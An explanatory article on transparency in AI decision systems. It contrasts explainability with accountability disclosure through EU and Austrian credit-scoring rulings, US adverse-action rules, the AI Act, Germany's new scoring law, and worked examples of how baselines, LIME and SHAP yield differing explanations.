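# Explainability and accountability disclosure in AI systems

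## Two meanings of transparency

Transparency in artificial intelligence (AI) means openness about how a system works, what went into it and who is responsible for it. *Transparency in artificial intelligence* (Larsson and Heintz, 2020) cites a count of 84 sets of ethical guidelines from around the world, in which transparency was the most common principle. People agree on transparency easily partly because the word has two meanings, so those who want quite different things can both use it.

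Transparency can mean explainability, the degree to which people can get a correct and understandable account of why a system produced an output. A bank customer who asks why a computer turned down her loan is asking for an explanation. Transparency can also mean accountability disclosure, which is giving information about the decisions, people, tests and incidents behind a system so that someone has to answer for them. The same customer is asking for accountability disclosure if she wants to know who built the model, who tested it, and who decided it was good enough to use on her.

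Such a system involves several parties. The developer, which EU law calls the provider, is the organisation that builds the system. The deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, such as the bank. The user operates the system or acts on its output, as a loan officer does. The affected person is the subject of the decision the system helps to make, and may never see the system.

### The UK guidance

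*Explaining decisions made with AI* (May 2020) advises organisations that use AI to make decisions about people. It comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, and The Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science and AI. Its chapter *What goes into an explanation?* separates outcome-based explanations from process-based ones. An outcome-based explanation clarifies the result of a particular decision in plain language. A process-based explanation shows that the organisation followed good governance while designing and using the system.

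They then list six types of explanation, most of which have both sides:

- *Rationale* gives the reasons for a decision in everyday words. Its process side covers how the organisation picked a model that it would be able to explain.
- *Data* covers which facts about the person went into the decision and where they came from, and also who chose the training data and how they vetted outside suppliers.
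- *Fairness* might tell someone whether a similar person of a different ethnicity would have received the same decision. The results of bias testing belong on the process side.
- *Safety and performance* is about accuracy, reliability, security and robustness. The ICO concedes that an organisation may be unable to guarantee accuracy for one individual, and asks it to show test results and uncertainty instead.
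- *Impact* deals with effects on the person and on society, and often suits delivery before the decision.
- *Responsibility* covers who develops and manages the system, and whom to contact for a human review.

The ICO describes the responsibility explanation as "in a strict sense, entirely process-based". Examining a single output does not reveal who approved the model.

The guidance has always been advice on good practice, and the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Part 2* makes clear that it is not a statutory code. It is under review because the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025. A statutory code on AI and automated decisions is due. In *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, the law firm Burges Salmon (2026) expected it before the end of the year, and Privacy Laws & Business's *UK Report November 2026* still carried an article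 on what to expect from it. A new Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September with the same powers, according to *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), a notice from DCMS, the UK's culture and digital department.

### What an explanation looks like

Some models, such as a short list of rules or a score that adds up a few weighted facts, are simple enough that anyone who reads them can see how they produce their outputs. This isn't true of a large neural network, so developers use post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method is used to explain an output after the model has produced it.

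Suppose a lender refuses every applicant who scores below 600. The average applicant scores 640, and one applicant scores 570. A feature attribution divides the model's output among its inputs. Here, it divides the 70-point gap between her score and the average into minus 50 for a short credit history, minus 35 for a missed payment, and plus 15 for a good income. A counterfactual explanation identifies a difference in the inputs that would have changed the outcome. If the model adds up the points for each input, she would have scored 605 without the missed payment and got the loan.

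Both statements can be true and useful, but the reader can't learn from them who set the cutoff at 600, or whether anyone checked that people with short credit histories really do default more often. The reader has to look for that kind of information in other documents. For the largest AI models, the main one is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its intended uses, tests, risks and safeguards.

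### Accountability as a relation

Publishing such a document does not by itself hold anybody to account. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, which may be an official or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist.

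Bovens divides the relation into three stages. First, the actor informs the forum, giving reasons as well as data when something has gone wrong. Then the forum questions the actor about whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate. Finally, the forum passes judgement. Scholars have disputed whether the possibility of sanctions belongs in the definition. Bovens thinks it does, because without it there is only "non-committal provision of information". The sanction need not be formal or even carried out, and bad publicity can be enough. Someone other than the forum can also impose it. For example, an ombudsman who can only expose mismanagement relies on parliament to press the minister.

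By this standard, transparency is only a precondition of accountability, because information can be public without any particular body scrutinising it. Bovens also excludes information that an actor gives to the general public at its own discretion. A system card that a company writes unprompted for a general audience would therefore fall short, though a regulator could still use it to question the company. In a later article, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens separates accountability as a mechanism, which requires another party, from accountability as a virtue, which people praise in responsible organisations and a company can claim on its own.

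Explanations and accountability disclosures differ at every stage of a system's lifecycle, from the choice of its purpose to its withdrawal. Much of the third column below is adapted from the ICO's list of process-based information.

| Stage | What an explanation reveals | What an accountability disclosure reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system predicts and what its score stands for | Who decided to automate the task, and what alternatives they weighed |
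| Data | Which facts about the person counted, and their source | Who chose and vetted the training data, and what faults they found |
| Training | Which inputs carry most weight in the model | Who chose the type of model and its target, and why |
| Testing | How often outputs of this kind are wrong | Who ran the tests, on which groups, and who saw the results |
| Release | How to read the output | Who judged the system ready, and how the contract divides responsibility |
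| Use | Why this person got this result | Who acted on the result, who can review it, and what incidents followed |
| Change and withdrawal | Why the same person might get a different result today | Who altered or stopped the system, when, and for what reason |

A deployer that bought its system may not be able to fill in the third column, even for itself. The Netherlands Court of Auditors found that ministries that had outsourced their algorithms knew little about them. When the auditors asked about quality, the responsible minister referred them to the supplier.

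### Disclosure and communication

Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) argue in *Reclaiming transparency* that explainability has been crowding out the older meaning of transparency. They distinguish a logic of disclosure from a logic of communication. An institution following the logic of disclosure releases original material, such as minutes, transcripts and datasets. This material may be hard to understand, but few people have handled it, so officials have had less chance to doctor it. Under the logic of communication, the institution keeps the material hidden and describes it to outsiders, so the party under scrutiny decides what to reveal and how to present it.

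The manoeuvre is older than AI. Busuioc and colleagues recall that when the European Central Bank was under pressure to open up, it used its annual reports to define transparency as structuring information so that the public can understand it, but resisted giving access to the raw material.

Busuioc and colleagues admit that the shift responds to a real difficulty in AI. A neural network can have hundreds of layers and billions of weights, and a person cannot understand it by looking at them. Developers add that disclosure would reveal trade secrets and help people cheat. Post-hoc explanations are appealing because they offer people reasons while keeping the model closed. Busuioc and colleagues object that such an explanation usually comes from a second, simpler model that only approximates the first and may even rely on different features. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin,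 who points out that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original model, making the original unnecessary. Several explanations may fit the same decision, and the developer, who has a stake in the answer, usually gets to choose among them. Researchers have also shown that a model's owner can build explanations that hide the model's biases from an auditor.

Busuioc and colleagues also doubt the objection that transparency helps people cheat. If a credit model rewards people for getting out of debt, those who "game" it by paying off their debts are doing what the lender wanted. The models most open to gaming rely on poor proxies, such as water use as a sign of benefit fraud, and Busuioc and colleagues would rather see those replaced than protected by secrecy. This argument works for well-chosen inputs, but it is weaker when the person probing the system is an attacker and there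 is no honest improvement to make.

Busuioc and colleagues criticised the European Commission's draft of the AI Act. It required high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the output, but largely left developers to judge what was sufficient. Supervisory authorities could demand training data and, on a reasoned request, source code, which is disclosure in the full sense. Confidentiality rules would then limit what the authorities could pass on to parliaments, journalists or campaign groups. Busuioc and colleagues call these outsiders "fire alarms" because an overstretched regulator depends on them to learn where to look. The draft gave affected people no way to complain to the authorities.

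The EU adopted the Act in 2024 with changes, including a right for anyone to complain to the authorities, so that objection no longer applies. The confidentiality remains. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) note that Article 78 of the adopted text protects legitimate trade secrets, and *High-risk AI transparency?* describes oversight bodies as having broad powers to obtain information within those limits. The main complaint, that the public mostly hears what developers choose to tell it, still has supporters. *Blind transparency* criticises the Act for putting AI providers and experts ahead of public participation.

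### Two replies

The sociologist Esposito (2023), in *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, accepts much of the same description but does not object to it. Esposito argues that explanation has always been a form of communication. When people explain what they did, they don't reveal the processes in their brains. They give reasons that suit the listener, and only if someone asks. An explanation succeeds when the listener understands enough to respond, object or ask for more. Esposito thinks it is a double standard to require machines to reveal their inner workings when nobody requires this of humans, and a harmful one if it makes the model less capable. On this view, explanations can give people a form of control even if they differ from the processes inside the algorithm.

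The comparison with humans is a good one, but it omits the ways a human explanation can be checked. When a manager explains a dismissal, emails, witnesses and employment tribunals may expose a false explanation. If nobody outside the company can compare an AI system's explanation with the model or its records, the listener can understand it perfectly, object to it intelligently and still be misled. Trust is a poor guide to whether an explanation is accurate. Aula and Erkkilä (2024), in *AI and transparency*, report an experiment in which explanations raised citizens' trust in algorithmic decisions more than access to the system did, and an inaccurate explanation might well do the same. Esposito writes that "Explainable AI gives no guarantee for Responsible AI", and Busuioc and colleagues agree. Esposito and Busuioc's group disagree about whether a good explanation can replace examining the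 system itself, and the answer seems to depend on whether anyone independent can test the explanation.

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, take the other side and criticise disclosure. They list ten limits of the idea that seeing a system is enough to understand it, let alone govern it. When Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, the engineers had complete access to the design but could not pinpoint the fault. Systems change, so a snapshot of the code goes out of date. An organisation can hide the one important record among thousands of unimportant ones. Exposure only disciplines those who can be shamed. Ananny and Crawford propose examining the institutions, people and data that a system connects, as well as its inner workings.

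Busuioc and colleagues partly answer this. They write that transparency was only ever meant to make things visible, not to control anyone, and that if nothing happens next, accountability has failed. They add that not every citizen needs to be able to read source code, as long as journalists and researchers can do it for them.

The argument that "seeing is not knowing" is stronger for a model's billion weights than for a contract, a test report or a log of complaints, which any patient lawyer can read. These documents are often missing. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, cite research on public-sector algorithms which found that the algorithm's purpose, the contract terms on data, and the plans for checking that it worked were among the things left unclear. They also borrow a useful distinction between nominal transparency, where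 the information is available, and effective transparency, where its audience can understand and use it.

### Explained or accounted for

A system's decisions can be explained even when nobody answers for how it was built and tested. Suppose the lender's letter to the applicant with 570 points correctly states her attribution and her counterfactual. She then asks who tested the model on people with short credit histories. The lender bought the model and does not know, and the developer has no contract with her and does not reply. She can still complain about the lender, but she cannot reach the people who decided how to test the model. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights treats this as a fault in the law in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concluding that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, who are often weaker and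 worse placed to spot the risks.

The reverse happened in October 2026. Burt (2026) reports in *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit...* that ten large AI developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, changed how they handle personal data or committed to do so after the UK regulator examined their practices. The regulator will check that they keep their promises, according to Heaton (2026) in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* This meets most of what Bovens asks for: named actors, a forum that questioned them, and legal powers in reserve. But the promises concern clearer information about training data and easier ways for people to exercise their rights. As Heaton describes them, none of them would let someone find out why a chatbot produced a particular sentence about her. The regulator accepts that it is still unclear how a person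 can get her details out of a model already trained on them.

Four questions help to sort out such cases.

1. Who wrote the account? A developer that describes its own model has all the discretion that worries Busuioc and colleagues, and an outside auditor has less of it.
2. Who could check it? Checking takes access and also skill, and Aula and Erkkilä warn that many transparency measures lack a "critical audience" with both.
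3. What could follow from it? For the actor this may be a fine or only embarrassment; for the affected person it may be a fresh decision.
4. What did someone keep secret, and why? The usual reasons are trade secrets, privacy, security and the fear of gaming, meaning that people change their behaviour or data to get a better decision without deserving it. Secrecy also comes in degrees. Under tiered disclosure the public, affected persons, auditors and authorities each receive different information, and Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, discuss a version that runs through the authorities, with a ruling on an Austrian credit score as their example.

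## Explaining a refused phone contract in Austria

The ruling on the Austrian credit score arose from a mobile operator's refusal to sign or extend a phone contract for 10 euros a month with a woman called CK in the court papers. The operator refused because an automated credit assessment by another company, the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), had rated her as a poor risk.

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. Where it permits them, the person can usually give her own view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Under Article 15(1)(h) she can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to give CK this information. D&B went to court, arguing that because of a trade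 secret it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

According to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's later judgment in the case, D&B had sent CK a score and stated that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that she could not work out from this how D&B had arrived at the score. The decision became final, but D&B sent her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, refused to do so because it thought D&B had done enough. CK then sued the city in the Administrative Court of Vienna.

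More seriously, that court noticed that the score D&B had disclosed showed very good credit standing, while the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not afford 10 euros a month. The phrase "equal weighting" is easy to understand, but it apparently described a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal. The court feared that any company could give false statements if people had no means of checking them.

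It appointed an expert, who concluded that D&B had to give CK at least four things:

1. the personal data that D&B had turned into factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex
2. the mathematical formula behind the score
3. the value D&B had assigned to her for each factor
4. the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as the limits of an age band.

The expert also wanted CK to get a list of the scores D&B had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answers by seeing whether the formula produced the scores D&B gave out. But the list would contain other people's personal data, and D&B was already claiming a trade secret. In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this information CK was entitled to.

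### When a score counts as a decision

A credit agency can argue that it only supplies a number and that the bank or phone company decides. The bank may not know how the agency produced the number. The CJEU suspended CK's case while it dealt with this argument in a German case about the credit bureau SCHUFA. The German consumer federation vzbv notes in *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) that SCHUFA says it holds data on about 68 million people, almost the whole adult population.

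In December 2023 the CJEU rejected the argument and held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score relies heavily on it. The case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen* explains that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases, so treating scoring as mere preparation would exempt the step that practically decided the outcome from the rules on automated decisions.

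The affected person therefore has a claim against the agency, even though she never signed anything with it. The loan applicant with 570 points may not have such a claim against the developer that sold her lender its model, because the developer may never have handled her data.

### The right to an explanation

On 27 February 2025 the CJEU held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. The Court's main reason was that CK can hardly use her Article 22 right to contest the decision without understanding the reasons for it.

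If the assessment the operator actually used differed from the one D&B disclosed, D&B had to explain how it reached the actual result and why the two differed. CK could also demand the actual credit profile if D&B had never given it to her.

The Court did not adopt the expert's list. It held that a company does not meet its duty by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company also cannot plead that its model is too complicated to explain. The expert wanted the formula so that someone could test D&B's account, while the Court was concerned with whether CK would understand that account. Both concerns are reasonable, because a company could claim to have complied by sending a layperson algebra she can't follow, or could send her a clear summary that is wrong.

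The Court said the Vienna court "could" find a counterfactual explanation, showing how far different personal data would have changed the result, sufficiently transparent and intelligible for profiling like CK's. National judges may therefore accept counterfactuals, but companies don't have to use them.

Twelve days later, Austria's data protection authority wrote to the financial services trade association, warning agencies to expect a high standard for explanations (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). A general description of the method would probably not be enough. The explanation had to address the individual case, and an agency that failed to provide one could face a fine.

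### What a counterfactual leaves out

Under an invented scorecard, a phone company accepts anyone who scores at least 70. An applicant who scores 65 is refused, but she would have scored 75 and been accepted if she lived in another area of the city.

| | Her score | Her score in the other area |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 20 | 30 |
| Age | 15 | 15 |
| Payment history | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 65 | 75 |
| Pass mark | 70 | 70 |
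| Result | Refused | Accepted |

The agency tells her in writing that she would have scored 75 and got the contract with an address in the other area. This statement is true and is the kind the CJEU had in mind. Knowing this, she can have her address corrected if she has moved and the agency still has the old one. If most people in her area belong to an ethnic minority, she may have grounds for a discrimination complaint. She can also ask a person at the phone company to look at her payment history and ignore where she lives.

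But like the refused loan applicant, she can't tell from the letter who chose area as a factor, or why. Perhaps a statistician found that it predicted unpaid bills, or perhaps address data were cheap and covered nearly everybody. The counterfactual would be just as true if the agency had assigned the points for area at random.

To find out whether area predicts default, someone would have to compare past customers who had the same age and payment history but lived in different areas. If 40 in every 1,000 failed to pay in both places, the 10-point gap has no basis. If 80 failed to pay in her area and 40 in the other, area helps predict default, though people can still argue about whether it is fair to judge her by her neighbours' record. Even this test is incomplete, because the company never learns whether the people it refused would have paid.

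The pass mark may also be stricter than the company's finances require. Suppose the company earns 60 euros from a customer who pays and loses 240 euros on one who defaults. If p is the probability of default, it breaks even when 240p = 60(1 − p), which gives p = 0.2. If fewer than one in five people with 65 points default, the company would make money by accepting them. The applicant can't make this argument because she doesn't have the default rate or the two amounts.

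"With a pass mark of 65, you would have got the contract" is also a true counterfactual, but the CJEU's version changes only the personal data and holds the company's choices, such as the pass mark, fixed. Even when only her data changes, more than one counterfactual is true, since 5 more points for age would also have been enough.

The expert's four items would not have explained why D&B had chosen those factors either. With the formula and the intervals, though, CK could have recalculated her score and caught a false account of it.

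### Claimed trade secrets

The GDPR protects trade secrets, but a company can't use them to refuse all information. Austrian law, as a rule, denied people access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that this breached EU law because the interests must be weighed in each case, and a member state can't fix the result in advance.

The Court also ruled that if a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court. That body then decides how much the person may see. Under this form of tiered disclosure, the company that benefits from secrecy does not decide what to withhold.

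CK had no outsider who could compare the explanation with the calculation, and this arrangement also provides one. The company risks fairly little, because the authority's staff have a legal duty of secrecy. The arrangement depends on the authority having the time and skill to check the calculation, and the Vienna court had needed an outside expert. The person also has to argue about documents she may never see. In lawsuits about the theft or misuse of trade secrets, EU law lets judges limit access to a small group, which must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. The Vienna court asked what rights CK would have in a confidential review, and the CJEU left that to the balancing in each case.

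Companies may also fail to cooperate. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes a May 2025 judgment against another credit agency, in a dispute that began in 2018. The agency denied making automated decisions and claimed trade secrecy, but never submitted the alleged secrets despite the court's repeated requests. It also claimed to have no specific scores for the man who complained, but it emerged during the proceedings that it had sent companies scores for him in 2016 and 2018, both meaning "very good creditworthiness". The court gave the agency four weeks to explain itself properly.

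### Two Austrian rulings of June 2026

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court has since narrowed what people can demand. On 11 June 2026 it ruled on a man's request for the statistics that a credit bureau had used to calculate his score. A lower court had accepted his argument that the statistics were his personal data because the bureau had linked them to his age and place of residence. PPC Land reports that the Supreme Administrative Court disagreed. It held that the score is personal data, but that general economic statistics don't become personal data merely because a bureau uses them to calculate it.

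The court did not decide whether a bureau must disclose such figures as part of the "logic involved", because that question belonged to parallel proceedings. The answer matters because, on the invented scorecard, the applicant's total of 65 is clearly her personal data but the default rate for her whole area probably is not. She would need that rate to question whether area should count.

Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), a second judgment from the same day, concerns a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. A poor score could lead the company to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments. The lower court thought this possibility was enough to give him a right to an explanation. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned that decision because the lower court had not established that any specific automated decision had affected him. On this reading, a person can't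 use Article 15(1)(h) to learn how an agency scores her before she applies for a loan, and a customer whom a shop offers only payment in advance, without explanation, must first show that a score was the cause.

### SCHUFA's explanation and noyb's lawsuit

In Germany, the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden reached the opposite conclusion in late 2025, after the SCHUFA case had returned to it. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the claimant had applied for a 5,000-euro loan in 2018. SCHUFA gave her 85.96% on a scorecard made specially for that bank, and the bank read this as "significantly increased to high risk". She had no negative payment entries. SCHUFA told her which types of data it generally used, and in 2020 Hesse's data protection commissioner accepted that as sufficient.

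The court held that SCHUFA must identify the data it actually used, rank them by influence and explain how changes in them would alter the score. It must also explain why those kinds of data predict creditworthiness, and why 85.96% counted as a high risk. SCHUFA can keep the formula and the comparison groups secret. The court was not persuaded by SCHUFA's broader claim of confidentiality, because SCHUFA had since announced a new score that people could calculate themselves. According to the chamber of commerce IHK Saarland, the commissioner must now act against SCHUFA but can choose how. The court allowed an appeal.

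An agency that has to explain why a factor predicts default must give more than a counterfactual. In the invented case, it would have to give some reason for counting area at all.

Scores that rely on area are also used in practice. The Vienna privacy group noyb reported that it had already won a decision against the Austrian agency KSV1870, whose automated score had led an energy supplier to reject a customer automatically. In June 2026 noyb filed for an injunction against CRIF, another Austrian agency. noyb's *Secret scoring* alleges that CRIF has no financial information on about 90% of the people in its database and scores them between 250 and 700 from age, gender and address alone. Phone operators, banks, energy suppliers and online shops buy these scores. noyb also plans an action for damages and hopes for about 500 euros a person.

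noyb's *Over 40,000 CRIF queries* analysed about 28,000 scores from people who had joined the group's project. Women averaged 547 points and men 522. The average in Linz was 513, compared with 530 outside the three largest cities. Scores rose by about 2.6 points per year of age, which would put a 65-year-old roughly 100 points above a 25-year-old. The participants were not a random sample, and averages can't reveal the formula. The text names age as the strongest influence, but noyb's chair, Max Schrems, thought address mattered most and age only a little. Outsiders who have only the outputs can easily end up with conflicting explanations like these.

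noyb has also tried to test whether the scores mean anything. In February 2026, noyb's *CRIF case shows* described a comparison of the scores with participants' real finances, made with a professor of financial mathematics. The early signs were that the two had little to do with each other. This is a preliminary finding by one side of a lawsuit, but it is the right test, and one that a refused customer could not run alone. CRIF has told its business customers that its method is scientific and that neither the authority nor the courts had ever objected to its scoring procedure.

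CRIF also denies that its scores are decisive for the companies that buy them, according to noyb. If a court agreed, the scores would not count as decisions under the SCHUFA ruling, and the right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) would not apply.

So far CRIF has lost on a different point, how it obtained its data. noyb's *Supreme Court* (2026) reports that in several separate cases Austria's Supreme Court found that CRIF had unlawfully taken data from address brokers, who held it for marketing. Nobody could have discovered this from a counterfactual, which can show a person that her address lowered her score by 10 points but not that the agency should never have bought the address.

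### Reasons for refusal in the United States

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, have required American lenders that refuse credit to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Telling her that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. CK would have avoided several years of litigation under such a rule. The duty applies whether a person or a machine made the decision, and the lender normally has 30 days to notify the applicant.

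She might not have learned much, though. The official commentary on Regulation B says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It also says the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough. The lender must give the real reason even if its link to creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant, such as the age of a car. The applicant with 65 points might receive a notice that lists only "area of residence". She would learn less from this than from a counterfactual, because it would not show how much the area mattered.

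The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tried to make these notices more informative. In a 2022 circular, it took the position that lenders may not use a model, however complex, if they can't identify the specific reasons for their decisions. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned lenders against ticking the nearest box on its sample form when the true reason was different or more specific. The Bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The Act and Regulation B still require specific reasons, but lenders and courts now have to work out how specific those reasons must be without a published view from the Bureau.

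### The AI Act and the proposed GDPR changes

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides a separate right to an explanation of significant decisions that a deployer bases on output from certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The affected person can ask the deployer, which in CK's case would be the phone operator, for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies even if a human took part, so it covers decisions that fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

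Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. But in May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, including the rule that classifies credit scoring as high-risk. Although Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter, it has little to apply to until that classification takes effect. A refused customer probably can't rely on it before December 2027.

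The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR. Information would no longer be personal data for an organisation that has no means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person, and PPC Land sees the same thinking in the Austrian judgment on statistics. This would make little difference to an agency that scores people by name. Two other proposals matter more for cases like CK's. One would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The other would let a company refuse access requests that people misuse for purposes other than protecting their data. The Datenschutzbehörde expected the negotiations to take at least two to three years (*Newsletter Nr. 03/25*, 2025).

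### Justification instead of explanation

The explanation given to the applicant with 65 points doesn't include a good reason for the role of her area or for the pass mark, so perhaps the law should require companies to justify their decisions instead of explaining them. The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed something close to this in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). For high-risk inferences, a company would have to show why the data are an acceptable basis, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and methods are reliable.

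Germany has just put part of this idea into law. The SCHUFA judgment had cast doubt on the country's old scoring rule, and a new one took effect on 20 November 2026. Under the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026), companies may use personal data for scoring only if a scientifically recognised statistical method proves that the data are relevant to the behaviour the score predicts. They may not use addresses, age, sex, names, bank transactions or data from social networks, however well these predict that behaviour. Only payment history would still be allowed on the invented scorecard, and a score of the kind that noyb attributes to CRIF would have no permitted data left to use.

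The ban on using addresses was the contentious part. *Bundestag stärkt Rechte von Verbraucher:innen bei der Kreditvergabe* (2026), from the research institute iff, welcomed it because address data can lead to unfair ratings. Bitkom (2026), the digital industry's association, objected that it allowed no exceptions. Statistics can't settle this, because two people may agree that area predicts default and still disagree about whether a lender should use it.

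The German legislators kept explanation rather than replacing it with justification, and CK's case suggests that they were right. Her first problem was that the score she had received did not match the refusal. Even if D&B had produced an excellent study showing that its model worked for thousands of people, she would not have known what it had done with her data. People need an explanation to find a wrong address or a misread record. The new law entitles them to learn which data and criteria went into their score, how much weight the most influential ones had, how informative the score is and who received it. They can then contest the decision and have a human make it. The text in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), the federal law gazette, also requires lenders to explain automated credit checks and review them on request.

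The statistical proof is not on the list of things people can request. Presumably it goes to the supervisory authority if the authority asks. That makes some sense, since few applicants could judge a validation study, but it leaves the authority to decide whether, and how closely, to check the justification.

SCHUFA's new score tests how much explanation can achieve when very little about the scoring is secret. The consumer guide Biallo (2026) reports that the score awards points on twelve criteria and that, according to SCHUFA, age, origin, sex and name play no part. vzbv collected complaints about the score between March and May 2026. These were striking cases from consumer advice centres, so they can't show how common the problems are. Explanation failed some people, who could not find out which criterion had lowered their score. Others understood the criterion and objected to it. "What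 does my flat have to do with my finances?" asked one. A 22-year-old complained that the score treated the ordinary circumstances of his age as a risk. Age itself may not be a criterion, but the age of a person's oldest credit card is, and someone aged 22 cannot have held one for fifteen years.

Even the German law does not require a lender to justify its pass mark. Lenders should arguably be free to choose how much risk to take, because they bear the losses. But on the figures above, a phone company that refuses people with a one-in-ten chance of default is turning away customers it would expect to profit from. A regulator could ask companies for the default rate at their pass mark without setting the mark for them.

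## Explanation methods that disagree about one decision

The Wiesbaden court held that SCHUFA must rank the data behind a credit score by influence. There is usually more than one correct way to do this, and the ranking depends on choices that the company makes and the recipient rarely sees.

### One applicant, two main reasons

Suppose a lender uses this formula:

score = income − 2 × debts

Income is in thousands of euros a year, and debts is the number of loans the applicant already has. A woman who earns 30,000 euros and has 6 debts scores 30 − 12 = 18. The lender requires 28, so it refuses her.

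A feature attribution divides her shortfall between the two inputs. The lender first has to pick a baseline, meaning someone to compare her with. For a linear model, which only adds up weighted inputs, each input then has a simple contribution:

contribution = weight × (value − baseline value)

The weight is 1 for income and −2 for debts. The lender could compare her with the average applicant or with the average approved applicant.

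| | Average applicant | Average approved applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline income and debts | 32 and 3 | 45 and 4 |
| Baseline score | 26 | 37 |
| Contribution of income | 1 × (30 − 32) = −2 | 1 × (30 − 45) = −15 |
| Contribution of debts | −2 × (6 − 3) = −6 | −2 × (6 − 4) = −4 |
| Her score minus the baseline score | −8 | −19 |
| Main reason | Debts | Income |

Both columns are correct, and in each the contributions add up exactly to the gap. The lender can truthfully write that she was refused mainly because of her debts, which might lead her to pay off loans, or mainly because of her income, which might lead her to look for a better job. Neither reason shows her that she needs 10 more points to pass, which she could get by paying off five loans or earning another 10,000 euros.

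*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely have a neutral baseline, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can change the attribution fundamentally. According to *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), a common practice is to compare refused applicants with someone whose values are at or near the maximum. If the lender compared the woman with a person who earns 100,000 euros and has no debts, income would account for 70 of the 82 missing points. Income would probably be the main reason for most other refused applicants too, so it is a poor guide to any one case.

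An input's contribution can even change sign depending on the comparison group. In an example from *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025), an input contributes −3 against one group and +12 against another. Raising that input slightly would lower the person's score in both cases.

American law leaves open which group an applicant should be compared with. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) observes that neither the credit statutes nor Regulation B properly define a "principal reason". In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) point out that the regulation and its official commentary describe comparisons both with all applicants and with those at or slightly above the pass mark. They simulated an applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using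 53% of her available revolving credit, such as credit cards. Her record and the model stayed the same, but the main reason changed with the comparison group. It was her late payments when she was compared with a broad group of applicants who had narrowly passed, and her use of revolving credit when she was compared with successful applicants whose payment histories were more like hers.

### LIME and Shapley values

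A neural network has no single weight for income, because the effect of income may depend on everything else in the record. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input contributed to such a model's output, and using them doesn't require understanding the model's inner workings.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's record and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted formula to the results, giving more importance to the copies closest to the original. The weights in this formula are the explanation. Someone has to choose how many copies to make and what counts as close. A basic version of LIME would recover the weights 1 and −2 from the lender's formula. These weights show how sensitive the score is to small changes and involve no comparison with other applicants.

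SHAP is based on Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among cooperating players. To calculate them for a model, one starts with the baseline record, changes its inputs one at a time to the applicant's values, and records how much the output changes at each step. The change from each input can depend on the order, so an input's Shapley value is its average change over every possible order.

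Suppose a lender accepts only people who have both a job and a bank account. If the baseline is someone with neither, whichever is added second changes the result from refusal to acceptance, so each gets half the credit when averaged over both orders. But if the baseline person already has a job, the account gets all the credit. Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the same arithmetic in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* to show that two attributions can differ without either containing an error.

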